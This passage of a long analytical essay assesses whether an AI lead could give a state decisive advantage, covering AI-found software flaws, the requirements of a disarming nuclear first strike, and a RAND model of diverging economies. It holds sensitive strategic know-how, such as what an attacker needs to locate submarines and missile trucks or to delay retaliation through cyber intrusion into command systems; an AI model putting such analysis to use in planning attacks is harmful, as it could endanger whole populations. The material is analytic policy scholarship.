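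Hoarding flaws also puts the holder at risk, because its own hospitals, banks and ministries run much the same software, and a rival four to seven months behind will soon be able to find the same flaws. The shorter the lead, the stronger the case for repairing first. Repairs also reduce the holder's stock of usable flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations, many of them Anthropic's partners, disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

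Stolen intelligence is the gain most likely to outlast the lead, because a rival cannot take back documents that have been copied. A holder could copy a rival's weapon designs, diplomatic messages or model weights. It could also learn how far behind the rival was, which the CIA failed to do with the Soviet bomb. A government that could read its rival's laboratory files would know when its lead was about to end, and might feel more pressure to use that lead before then. This intelligence would help a state bargain or prepare for war, but it would not force anyone to obey.

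Coercion requires a threat that the target believes and cannot remove. An attacker who proves that it has access, say by shutting down one power station, also tells the target's engineers what to look for. The atomic bomb had no such weakness, since using one in 1945 did nothing to make the next less effective. With access to thousands of systems, an attacker could reveal a few and keep the rest, which makes the threat more credible. The target could still disconnect its most important systems, restore others from backups, or answer with conventional or nuclear weapons. (Whether cyberattacks could disable nuclear command itself is a separate question.)

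Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on a state's weapons programme, had a limited effect. The malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. An attack on many sectors at once would do far more damage, and could matter a great deal at the start of a war, when even a few days of confusion help the attacker. A cyber lead would therefore be much more useful to a state with strong armed forces than to a state without them or a company.

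### Whether the advantage would last

Anthropic wrote that cyber abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It also wrote that these abilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It hopes that defenders can gain a durable advantage if they act before the abilities spread.

Some critics think Mythos Preview changed less than Anthropic claimed. When the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, tried it, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. He saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, went on sale without causing a catastrophe,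 though its safeguards may be part of the reason.

Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a large advance at turning known flaws into working attacks. It was less sure that the model was a large advance at finding flaws, because the surge in discoveries may reflect how much money companies spent on searching. If older and public models can find most of the same flaws given enough attempts, then compute matters more than the model, and a secret lead would not leave a rival with plenty of chips defenceless.

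The attacker's advantage also depends on whether flaws run out. The curl result suggests that they might, at least in code that many people have checked with good tools. Better models would then find fewer flaws each year, and the advantage would fade as defenders caught up. Zero Energy is evidence against this, because a stronger model got through a network that specialists had hardened and that the previous model could not enter. But the network's defenders had not used a comparable model to check the design, as they might in future. Haigh thinks that existing tools and standards can protect Britain from AI-powered attacks if organisations adopt them quickly. He wants them to repair exposed systems within hours instead of days.

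A state could keep a lead even if no single model stayed ahead for long. Anthropic had the strongest published results in the spring and OpenAI had them in the autumn, so neither company led for a year, but the leading models in AISI's tests were American throughout. A government able to call on both companies would have had a continuous advantage. Nothing Anthropic published suggests that the US government had used Mythos Preview in this way.

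A limit on training would end that renewal. If every developer had stopped at Mythos Preview's level in April, Astra would not exist, and public models would probably have matched Mythos Preview within about a year, provided their developers kept publishing. The limit would not have removed access that someone had already planted, or recovered documents already stolen.

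## A disarming strike on a nuclear-armed rival

A state that had copied a rival's secret files and planted backdoors in its networks would still face the rival's nuclear weapons. To dominate that rival by force, it would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, known as its second strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether AI could do this in a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs, and later discussed the details with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy uses Russia to show how a second strike protects a weaker state. The American economy is about fifteen times larger than Russia's, but the United States loses its leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk a nuclear war.

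### Everything in the same few minutes

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons a counterforce strike, and they call one that destroys all of them a "splendid first strike". Nuclear powers guard against such a strike by spreading their weapons over several kinds of launcher, each hard to destroy for a different reason.

| Target | What protects it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
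| Submarines at sea | Nobody else knows where they are | The position of every boat, and a weapon near each |
| Missiles on trucks | They move and hide | Sightings fresh enough to aim at |
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete, and a launch within minutes | Near-direct hits before the order to fire |
| Bombers | They can take off at short notice | Hits on the airfields before the crews leave |
| Command systems | Deep bunkers and many duplicates | A way to block or delay the order to retaliate |

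Any disarming strike has to be fast, because many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, which means firing once their sensors show an attack on the way. A land-based missile takes almost 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a missile fired on a low path from a submarine can cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on AI and deterrence, thinks leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply. On those figures, a surprise attack from close by could land before leaders gave the order.

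Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime is the most feasible kind. Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons and most of their submarines in port during peacetime, so the attacker has to find only a handful of submarines at sea. This advantage disappears once the target raises its alert level and the trucks and submarines disperse. The attacker must also consider its target's allies. A Chinese strike on the United States, for instance, would leave British and French weapons untouched unless China attacked those as well.

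### The warheads that survive

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had 1,718 deployed warheads, on missiles or at bomber bases, and China had about 600 warheads in total. China has been adding roughly a hundred a year, so its number is probably higher now. The table shows how many warheads would survive a very successful strike, and the chance that none would if each warhead's survival were independent of the others.

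| Share destroyed | Russian warheads left | Chance that none is left | Chinese warheads left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 172 | 0% | 60 | 0% |
| 99% | 17 | 0% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 1.7 | 18% | 0.6 | 55% |

For an even chance of leaving Russia with nothing, the attacker would have to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 99.96%.

In practice, warheads survive or are destroyed in groups, because they share missiles and submarines. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If one Russian submarine with that load escaped, it would hold 12% of the deployed arsenal, so the strike would be at most 88% effective. This grouping makes a perfect strike somewhat more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes any failure much worse.

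How effective a disarming strike must be depends on the attacker. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, gives the example of a 95% effective strike, which would leave 86 Russian warheads or 30 Chinese ones, enough to do vast damage to the United States. Pimpale allows that an authoritarian government, or one already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two. A 99.9% effective strike might be enough for such a government.

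*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the decision as a formula. If π is the probability that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation when it fails, and I the up-front cost, the strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose retaliation would kill 100 million people. If a first strike has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation (π = 90%), the attacker must weigh an expected 10 million deaths against the prize. At 99%, the expected toll is still 1 million. The same paper argues that a race to AGI is different because the winner's control of AGI leaves the loser with no credible second strike. That assumes better AI can push π close to 1 against submarines, trucks, silos, bombers and bunkers together, which is the question here.

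The attacker also has to know π, and would have to estimate it from simulations because nobody can rehearse an attack on every launcher of a real enemy. Lalwani asks whether an American president would simply believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

### Missiles on trucks

AI is best suited to finding missile trucks. American satellites, aircraft and intercepts probably already produce more data than analysts can examine, and military parades in Beijing supply pictures for training software to recognise the trucks. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude.

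The area to bombard depends on how old a sighting is when the weapon lands. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, analysts take 30 minutes to spot it in an image, and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was seen, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cut the 30 minutes to nothing, the circle would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. The launcher could still move during the missile's flight, so the area would shrink further only if the warhead could receive new positions and steer towards them. These speeds and times are illustrative, and real launchers are mostly tied to roads.

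Defenders can undo much of this gain cheaply. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area of the circle. Governments can hang netting over roads, dig tunnels or build decoys, and in a crisis they can shoot down the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist expects AI to make military deception more effective and to act as a "fog of war machine", which would let deterrence hold.

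Pimpale agrees that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, but he still expects satellites and AI to locate most of the trucks. By the arithmetic above, finding most of them is not enough for a disarming strike without an excellent missile defence.

### Submarines

Seawater stops radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. But the boats are extremely quiet and the oceans are getting noisier. Nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew detected the other.

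To find submarines, AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that picks up the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that systems able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Pimpale suggests adding satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. At some frequencies, these can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it afterwards.

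An attacker would have to build all these instruments and place them across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, where their navies could sabotage foreign sensors. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine can also serve as a decoy. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond.

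*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service until late this century, so they would face sensing technology their designers had not planned for. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and a century of research in ten years would not change how far light and sound carry in seawater, but it might reveal a signal that nobody has thought of using to find submarines.

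Pimpale reports that in the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines, and that a secret 1983 study found that, on generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Winter-Levy agrees that Soviet submarines were vulnerable for a time, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but he says the United States never came close to being capable of a splendid first strike. The two accounts differ on how good the tracking was, but the United States did not attack.

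### Stopping the missiles that remain

A missile defence that stopped the surviving warheads would make up for an imperfect strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. A 99% effective strike on Russia's deployed warheads would leave 17. The defence could aim two or three interceptors at each, and about two warheads would still get through. A 90% effective strike would leave 172, of which the defence could stop about 24. A 99% effective strike on China would leave six, and the present interceptors would probably be enough to stop them, so small arsenals are much more exposed than large ones. These calculations leave out decoys, which cost less than interceptors and copy a warhead's radar and heat signature.

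AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, predict flight paths sooner and design lighter interceptors. But it would learn to recognise decoys from data on foreign missile tests, which rivals can disguise or stage to mislead the software. Winter-Levy mentions American discussion of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands of ground-based interceptors and put about 100,000 more in orbit. The United States has already begun work in this direction with its Golden Dome programme.

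States could also deliver warheads by smuggling them in or by using hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which uses the torpedo's earlier name, Status-6, raises the possibility that AI could help it evade anti-submarine forces. But the torpedo cannot reach inland command centres, missile fields or cities, so a state left with nothing else would have a weaker deterrent than before. Whether it would still be enough to deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker values its coast.

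### The order to retaliate

An attacker could stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could make mobile and airborne command posts easier to track. It would not help against bunkers 700 metres underground, because they would probably survive even a direct nuclear hit, and an attacker may already know where they are.

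Cyberattack is the hardest route to judge, and Winter-Levy regards it as the most plausible way for AI to matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's simulated network suggests that AI will find ways into systems that experts consider secure. But no defenders were watching that network. An attacker would have to stay undetected inside a real command system until the day of the strike, and discovery could itself start a war. The attacker could test its software only on a mock-up of the target, built from what its spies had learned. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects attackers to use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay those systems instead.

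A ten-minute delay would help an attacker whose missiles were already in the air, but it would be of little use against a submarine on patrol. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system designed to trigger retaliation if its leaders died.

### Wonder weapons

Better versions of existing weapons might not be enough, so much of the case for a decisive advantage depends on weapons that nobody has yet. Patell and Guest call these "wonder weapons", and RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025) listed them among the hard national security problems that AGI would raise. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping behind enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors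 for every enemy missile.

The best argument for taking such weapons seriously is how quickly AI has advanced some sciences. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, the Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet calculate that at the old rate of progress, predictions of protein structure would not have reached their present accuracy until the 2070s. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, when researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. Weapons programmes move far more slowly, and even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues conclude that an enemy's research might advance faster than the United States could repair its deterrent.

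Both examples are problems that a computer can largely solve. Someone still has to make a predicted compound, shape it into a part and test it. A weapon meant to disable every warhead at once would need tests close to full scale, which the rival might notice. Mouse-sized drones have tiny batteries, so agents would probably have to release them near their targets, and capturing one could alert the rival to the rest.

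In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects an early superintelligence to develop technologies people already foresee, as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in 1914, before it develops stranger ones. He also reasons that an attacker afraid of losing its lead would use the first method that worked. If he is right, rivals can prepare for the most likely weapons.

Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a government would keep one secret. They propose a more varied arsenal as a safeguard. The United States has developed weapons it never deployed, which would not fail in the same way as its present ones, and AI could help find more. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. A rival of the United States could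 preserve its own ability to retaliate in the same way. Pruet co-wrote both this work and the OpenAI paper on undersea sensing, so the two are not independent warnings.

Patell and Guest base their doubts about disarming a rival on a 2025 paper by Mitre and several colleagues, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article, and Coates' manuscript. The manuscript is unpublished, so it is harder to check than the other two.

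### What a better model would make cheaper

Pimpale answers most of these objections by arguing that the obstacles can be overcome at great expense, and that AI will make overcoming them cheap. In his illustration, each extra missile costs one side $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs the other $10 million, so the defence always loses the spending race. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

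That is a hundredfold fall in price, but his AI Frontiers article predicts a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile. If the rival then used a public model to make its missiles ten times cheaper too, the interceptor would again cost ten times as much as the missile. Pimpale's reversal therefore requires both very large savings and an AI gap that lasts throughout the building programme.

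Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research, 21–22% on administration and the remaining 31–51% on building and launching. If AI eliminated all research and administration costs, total spending would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching to between a fifth and a third of its present level. Pimpale argues that this is possible because the price of parts also includes research costs. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 though its components may cost a few thousand. But a country ordering 100,000 interceptors would spread its research costs over so many units that, even without AI, materials, factories and launches would make up most of the bill.

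Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) give a more general reason to expect delay. Most theories of military innovation concern particular weapons, such as the aircraft carrier or the atomic bomb. Ding and Dafoe studied general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, with electricity as their main case. They found that these technologies change armed forces broadly but late, mostly by raising productivity in the industries that supply the military. States with a strong industrial base in the new technology gain most. By this account, a rival's factories, engineers and training matter more than whether its model is six months old.

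Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, likewise thinks that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon speed up weapons manufacturing.

A disarming strike is partly an exception to Ding and Dafoe's pattern. A government could assign the work of preparing one to a few contractors and a small part of its forces, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, without waiting for the rest of the military to change. But the work would still depend on launch capacity, shipyards and electronics plants, which grow with the wider economy.

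### How large a lead, for how long

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. His scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, requires AI that can do most programming and routine office work and help engineers with the rest, but not superintelligence. He puts the present American lead over China at seven months. If that lead held, China would have a model matching the attacker's starting model for at least the last 17 months of a two-year programme, and for more than four years of a five-year one.

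The lead would therefore have to be several years, or the capability gap would have to widen so fast that a rival could not catch up with the leader's designs before they were built. At METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, a lag of seven months amounts to 14 months of ordinary progress, which is still short of several years. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation, but building would then have to accelerate as much as research, which is why Aschenbrenner's version needs robot factories. A limit on training would hold back the design work but would not stop a government from launching radar satellites or interceptors designed with existing models, so a rival would have to watch those programmes too.

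To respond in time, a rival with only public models would first have to notice the threat. After the Soviet test of 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that an AI breakthrough will leave any comparable trace. Thousands of new satellites would be easy to see, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space. But secrecy would force the attacker to go through with the strike, because a rival that does not know it is beaten cannot surrender.

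Pimpale assumes that Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal of any state without a strong AI industry, would have to rely on public models several years behind the frontier. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put public models four to six months behind. If developers keep releasing models with that lag, Russian engineers would have AI help nearly as good as the attacker's in designing decoys and securing command networks, though with far fewer chips. If the releases stopped, Pimpale's assumption would be about right after a few years.

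The quickest defences depend little on AI. Within days or weeks, an alarmed government could send more submarines to sea, disperse its missile trucks and prepare to launch on warning, long before anyone could put 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Building new submarines takes much longer. The first Columbia-class boat, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. A rival with a large and varied arsenal could therefore probably keep the ability to strike back at an AI leader only months ahead, but a state with a few dozen warheads and no submarines might not.

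In a commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib expect states that fear for their deterrent to adopt high-risk strategies to keep it. One is launch on warning, which is risky because it gives leaders only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and there have already been several false alarms.

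## RAND's model of two competing economies

A state that cannot disarm a rival today might try to outgrow it first. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February 2026 RAND paper by the economist Tobias Sytsma, models a leader and a follower in AI. It examines when the leader's head start fades, as Britain's did in machinery, and when it compounds.

A lead is a decisive economic advantage only if it reinforces itself, so that the gap grows. A leader twice as rich as its rival has no such advantage if the gap is closing, but a leader only 5% richer may have one if the gap is growing. Sytsma adds that the advantage need not be permanent.

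Public models were one reason for the study *Decisive Economic Advantage*. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that leads in AI could not last. In his own summary of the study, Sytsma replies that efficiency gains like R1's can close the gap in model capabilities without closing the gaps in how widely countries use AI or how much infrastructure they own.

### What a tenfold edge in AI labour is worth

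Each economy in the model makes a single good from capital, labour and technology. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so AI workers simply add to human ones. If a country has a AI workers for every human worker, and each is η times as productive as a person, its effective labour per person is 1 + ηa. Output per person is then

y = k^0.3 × [X(1 + ηa)]^0.7

where k is capital per person and X is the quality of the country's technology.

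The model follows gaps between the two countries, measured in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Δx is the gap in technology, Δz the gap in deployment (the logarithm of 1 + ηa) and Δh the gap in hardware. If investors quickly build up capital wherever it is most productive, the income gap becomes

Δy = Δx + Δz

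Sytsma calls this fast capital. With slow capital, the same income gap takes years to appear.

The formula gives how much a state gains from having ten times as much AI labour as a rival that runs the same public model. That question remained open after Kimi K3. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, assuming equal technology, η = 1 and fast capital.

| AI workers per human worker, state A | State B | A's income per person relative to B's |
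|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 10 | 9.2 times |

In the model, the leader's income advantage is very small while AI does little of the work and approaches tenfold once AI does nearly all of it. It cannot exceed tenfold unless the gaps between the two economies start to widen one another.

### The three equations

Sytsma describes that process with three equations, one for the yearly change in each gap:

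d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | If negative, how fast the follower catches up in technology; if positive, how strongly the leader's better technology speeds up its own progress | −0.30 to 0.50 |
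| λz | How fast the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Pull: how much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a richer economy adds to its hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |

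The catch-up rates shrink gaps exponentially, so at λx = −0.14 a technology gap left to itself halves every five years. The "min" and "max" terms mean that a country cannot use AI it has no chips to run. When the deployment gap the leader is aiming for exceeds its hardware gap, hardware limits deployment. Learning then comes only from the AI the leader can run, and τ pulls deployment back towards the limit.

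Sytsma based some of the ranges on evidence. For λz he used smartphones, whose share of users rose from 10% to 50% in four years, and for λh he used the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. For μ he used annual AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of national income. Learning and pull have no precedent, so he let both range from zero to very strong.

### Divergence without self-improving AI

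Suppose the head start is over, chips are plentiful, and λx and λz are both negative, so that either gap would close if left alone. The technology gap still widens if learning outweighs catch-up:

β·Δz > |λx|·Δx

The deployment gap widens if the pull of better technology outweighs catch-up:

ρ·Δx > |λz|·Δz

For both to happen at once, the ratio Δz/Δx has to be larger than |λx|/β and smaller than ρ/|λz|. Such a ratio exists only if |λx|/β is smaller than ρ/|λz|, which rearranges to

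β·ρ > λx·λz

Better AI spreads more widely, and wider use produces the data and experience that improve it further. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Any head start, however small, grows when learning times pull exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates.

Sytsma gives example values for several possible futures. In his flywheel case, learning and pull are both 0.9 and both catch-up rates are −0.2. The product of learning and pull (0.81) is larger than the product of the catch-up rates (0.04), so the gaps widen. In his "scaling wall" case, learning is 0.05, pull is 0.1 and both catch-up rates are −0.25. The first product (0.005) is now smaller than the second (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

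If hardware binds, the leader cannot deploy more AI until it has more chips, and a different loop takes over. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. With fast capital, the gaps widen if

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

The right-hand side contains μ because the hardware gap raises income, which pays for more hardware and offsets part of the follower's catch-up. In the flywheel case the figures are 0.09 and 0.02, so a chip shortage would slow the divergence but not stop it.

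A chip shortage can also stop the flywheel. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, learning is 0.2, pull is 0.4 and both catch-up rates are −0.15. The product of learning and pull is 0.08, which exceeds the product of the catch-up rates, 0.0225, so the flywheel condition is met. But with μ at 0.05, the hardware condition fails, at 0.01 against a required 0.015, and the gaps shrink very slowly. Two countries with the same AI and the same catch-up rates can therefore diverge or converge depending on whether the leader runs short of chips.

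Even the flywheel case reaches the hardware limit almost immediately in Sytsma's equations, because the deployment gap grows faster than the hardware gap from an equal start. The logarithmic gaps then grow by about 15% a year, compared with 70% if chips were plentiful.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. He counted how often the gaps closed, how often they widened, and how often the leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income.

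| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap under 100 times | Income gap reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
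| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Roughly 20% of the runs converged regardless of the length of the head start, because the conditions for divergence contain learning, pull, reinvestment and catch-up but not φ, ξ or ψ. A longer head start did give the leader more to compound. With fast capital, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 45.8% for a three-month head start to 62.0% for a two-year one.

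In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than its rival after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive advantages because the gap was still widening, but a rival with three quarters of the leader's income would not be helpless.

A hundredfold gap is extreme. *Decisive Economic Advantage* calculates that the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for 20 years. By comparison, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* puts Britain's income per person at about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times today, so that gap widened fivefold over two centuries that include the Industrial Revolution. Sytsma had earlier simulated growth differences of 25 points or more by 2045, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, between an economy where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research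 workforce and one that uses AI only as a tool. This result makes the 26-point figure less arbitrary, but both figures come from one economist's models.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the other 82, and the flywheel drove two. The flywheel drove so few because runs that began with it soon hit the hardware limit. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the fastest took three. The other 82 took about 14.5 years.

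Sytsma concludes that economic dominance does not require an intelligence explosion. That is true in his model, but without an explosion the model reached a hundredfold gap in only 82 of 4,000 runs, about 2%.

### How much the chosen ranges decide

A positive λx guarantees divergence in this model. Because the follower's catch-up rate in deployment is always negative, a positive λx makes the right-hand side of the flywheel condition negative, and learning times pull always exceeds it. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws. Most of the divergence in the simulations therefore follows from the range chosen for λx. Somewhat more than half of the remaining draws converged.

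The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's work on automated research. Sytsma starts with software progress of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, which means a laboratory's effective compute doubles every six months. He then assumes that AI makes this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lasting gap after copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53.

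This step is questionable. A leader whose research consistently runs four times as fast as its rival's adds the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year, and φ represents that constant addition in Sytsma's equations. With a positive λx, the yearly addition grows with the gap, so the leader's speed-up would have to keep increasing. The evidence so far does not show that the speed-up in a laboratory's own research sustains itself.

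The fastest catch-up rate in Sytsma's range, −0.30, may be too slow. Sytsma took it from studies of how quickly research loses its value. At that rate, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, and a follower that only copied the leader would settle about 3.3 years (1/0.30) behind. Public models trail closed ones by four to six months. For a follower that only copies, that lag implies a catch-up rate of −2 to −3. If half the follower's progress came from its own research, the rate would be −1 to −1.5, still more than three times as fast as −0.30.

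Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on agreements to pause AI, uses a much faster diffusion rate than Sytsma. In his model, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, so the gap halves in six and a half months. Gan calls his calibration illustrative. He fitted the rate to an assumed lag of six months and an assumed catch-up time of a year, so it isn't an independent measurement, but it does show how fast diffusion would be under the lags people usually discuss.

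Sytsma's technology gap covers a whole economy, and factories and working methods spread more slowly than downloadable model weights. The right rate of spread probably lies between his and Gan's, and public weights move it towards Gan's.

Whether faster copying prevents divergence depends on the model's other values. In the flywheel case with plentiful chips, λx would have to be below −4.05 (−0.81 divided by 0.2) to prevent it, which means the technology gap would have to halve about every two months. Neither Gan's rate nor the rate implied by the current lag of public models is fast enough. Once hardware becomes the limiting factor, as it soon would, λx only has to be below −0.9. The gap then has to halve every nine months, and both rates are fast enough. If chips are plentiful but learning, pull and deployment catch-up are at the middle of their ranges, halving every seven or eight months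 is enough. These thresholds are derived from Sytsma's numbers, but he does not calculate them himself.

So if developers keep publishing at about the present lag, public models could prevent much of the divergence that does not depend on self-reinforcing technology. Their effect on self-reinforcing technology is harder to judge, because Sytsma's equations contain only the differences between the countries, not the level either has reached. As long as research keeps accelerating, the gap widens even if the lag stays constant, and faster copying would only slow the widening.

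The equations also exaggerate how large the gaps become. If the logarithmic gap doubles every year, the leader's income goes from twice the follower's to 4 times, then 16, then 256. Sytsma notes that the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, which is plausible because they would have more to copy. He assumes that AI systems remain reliable and under their owners' control.

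### Work that AI cannot do

The formula for effective labour assumes that AI can replace people in every task. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption by adding the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of labour replaces another. He finds that a decisive advantage is still possible and that human bottlenecks matter less as AI becomes abundant.

That is correct only when the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, people become a bottleneck that no quantity of AI can relieve. At an elasticity of 0.5, a state with ten AI workers per person has 1.8 times the income of a rival with one, compared with 5.5 times under perfect substitution. With a hundred against ten, it has 1.09 times the rival's income, compared with 9.2 times. The tenfold lead therefore becomes less valuable as AI spreads, and the flywheel would stall. Better technology would still make the remaining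 human work more productive, so self-reinforcing research could keep widening the income gap.

*AGI is not a milestone* raises the related objection that even if AI reached an agreed level of general ability, its effect on productivity would have to wait for many complementary innovations in each industry. In Sytsma's terms, pull would be weak at first, however good the models were. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's economic winners* likewise argues that leading in frontier models does not guarantee the United States and China the largest economic gains.

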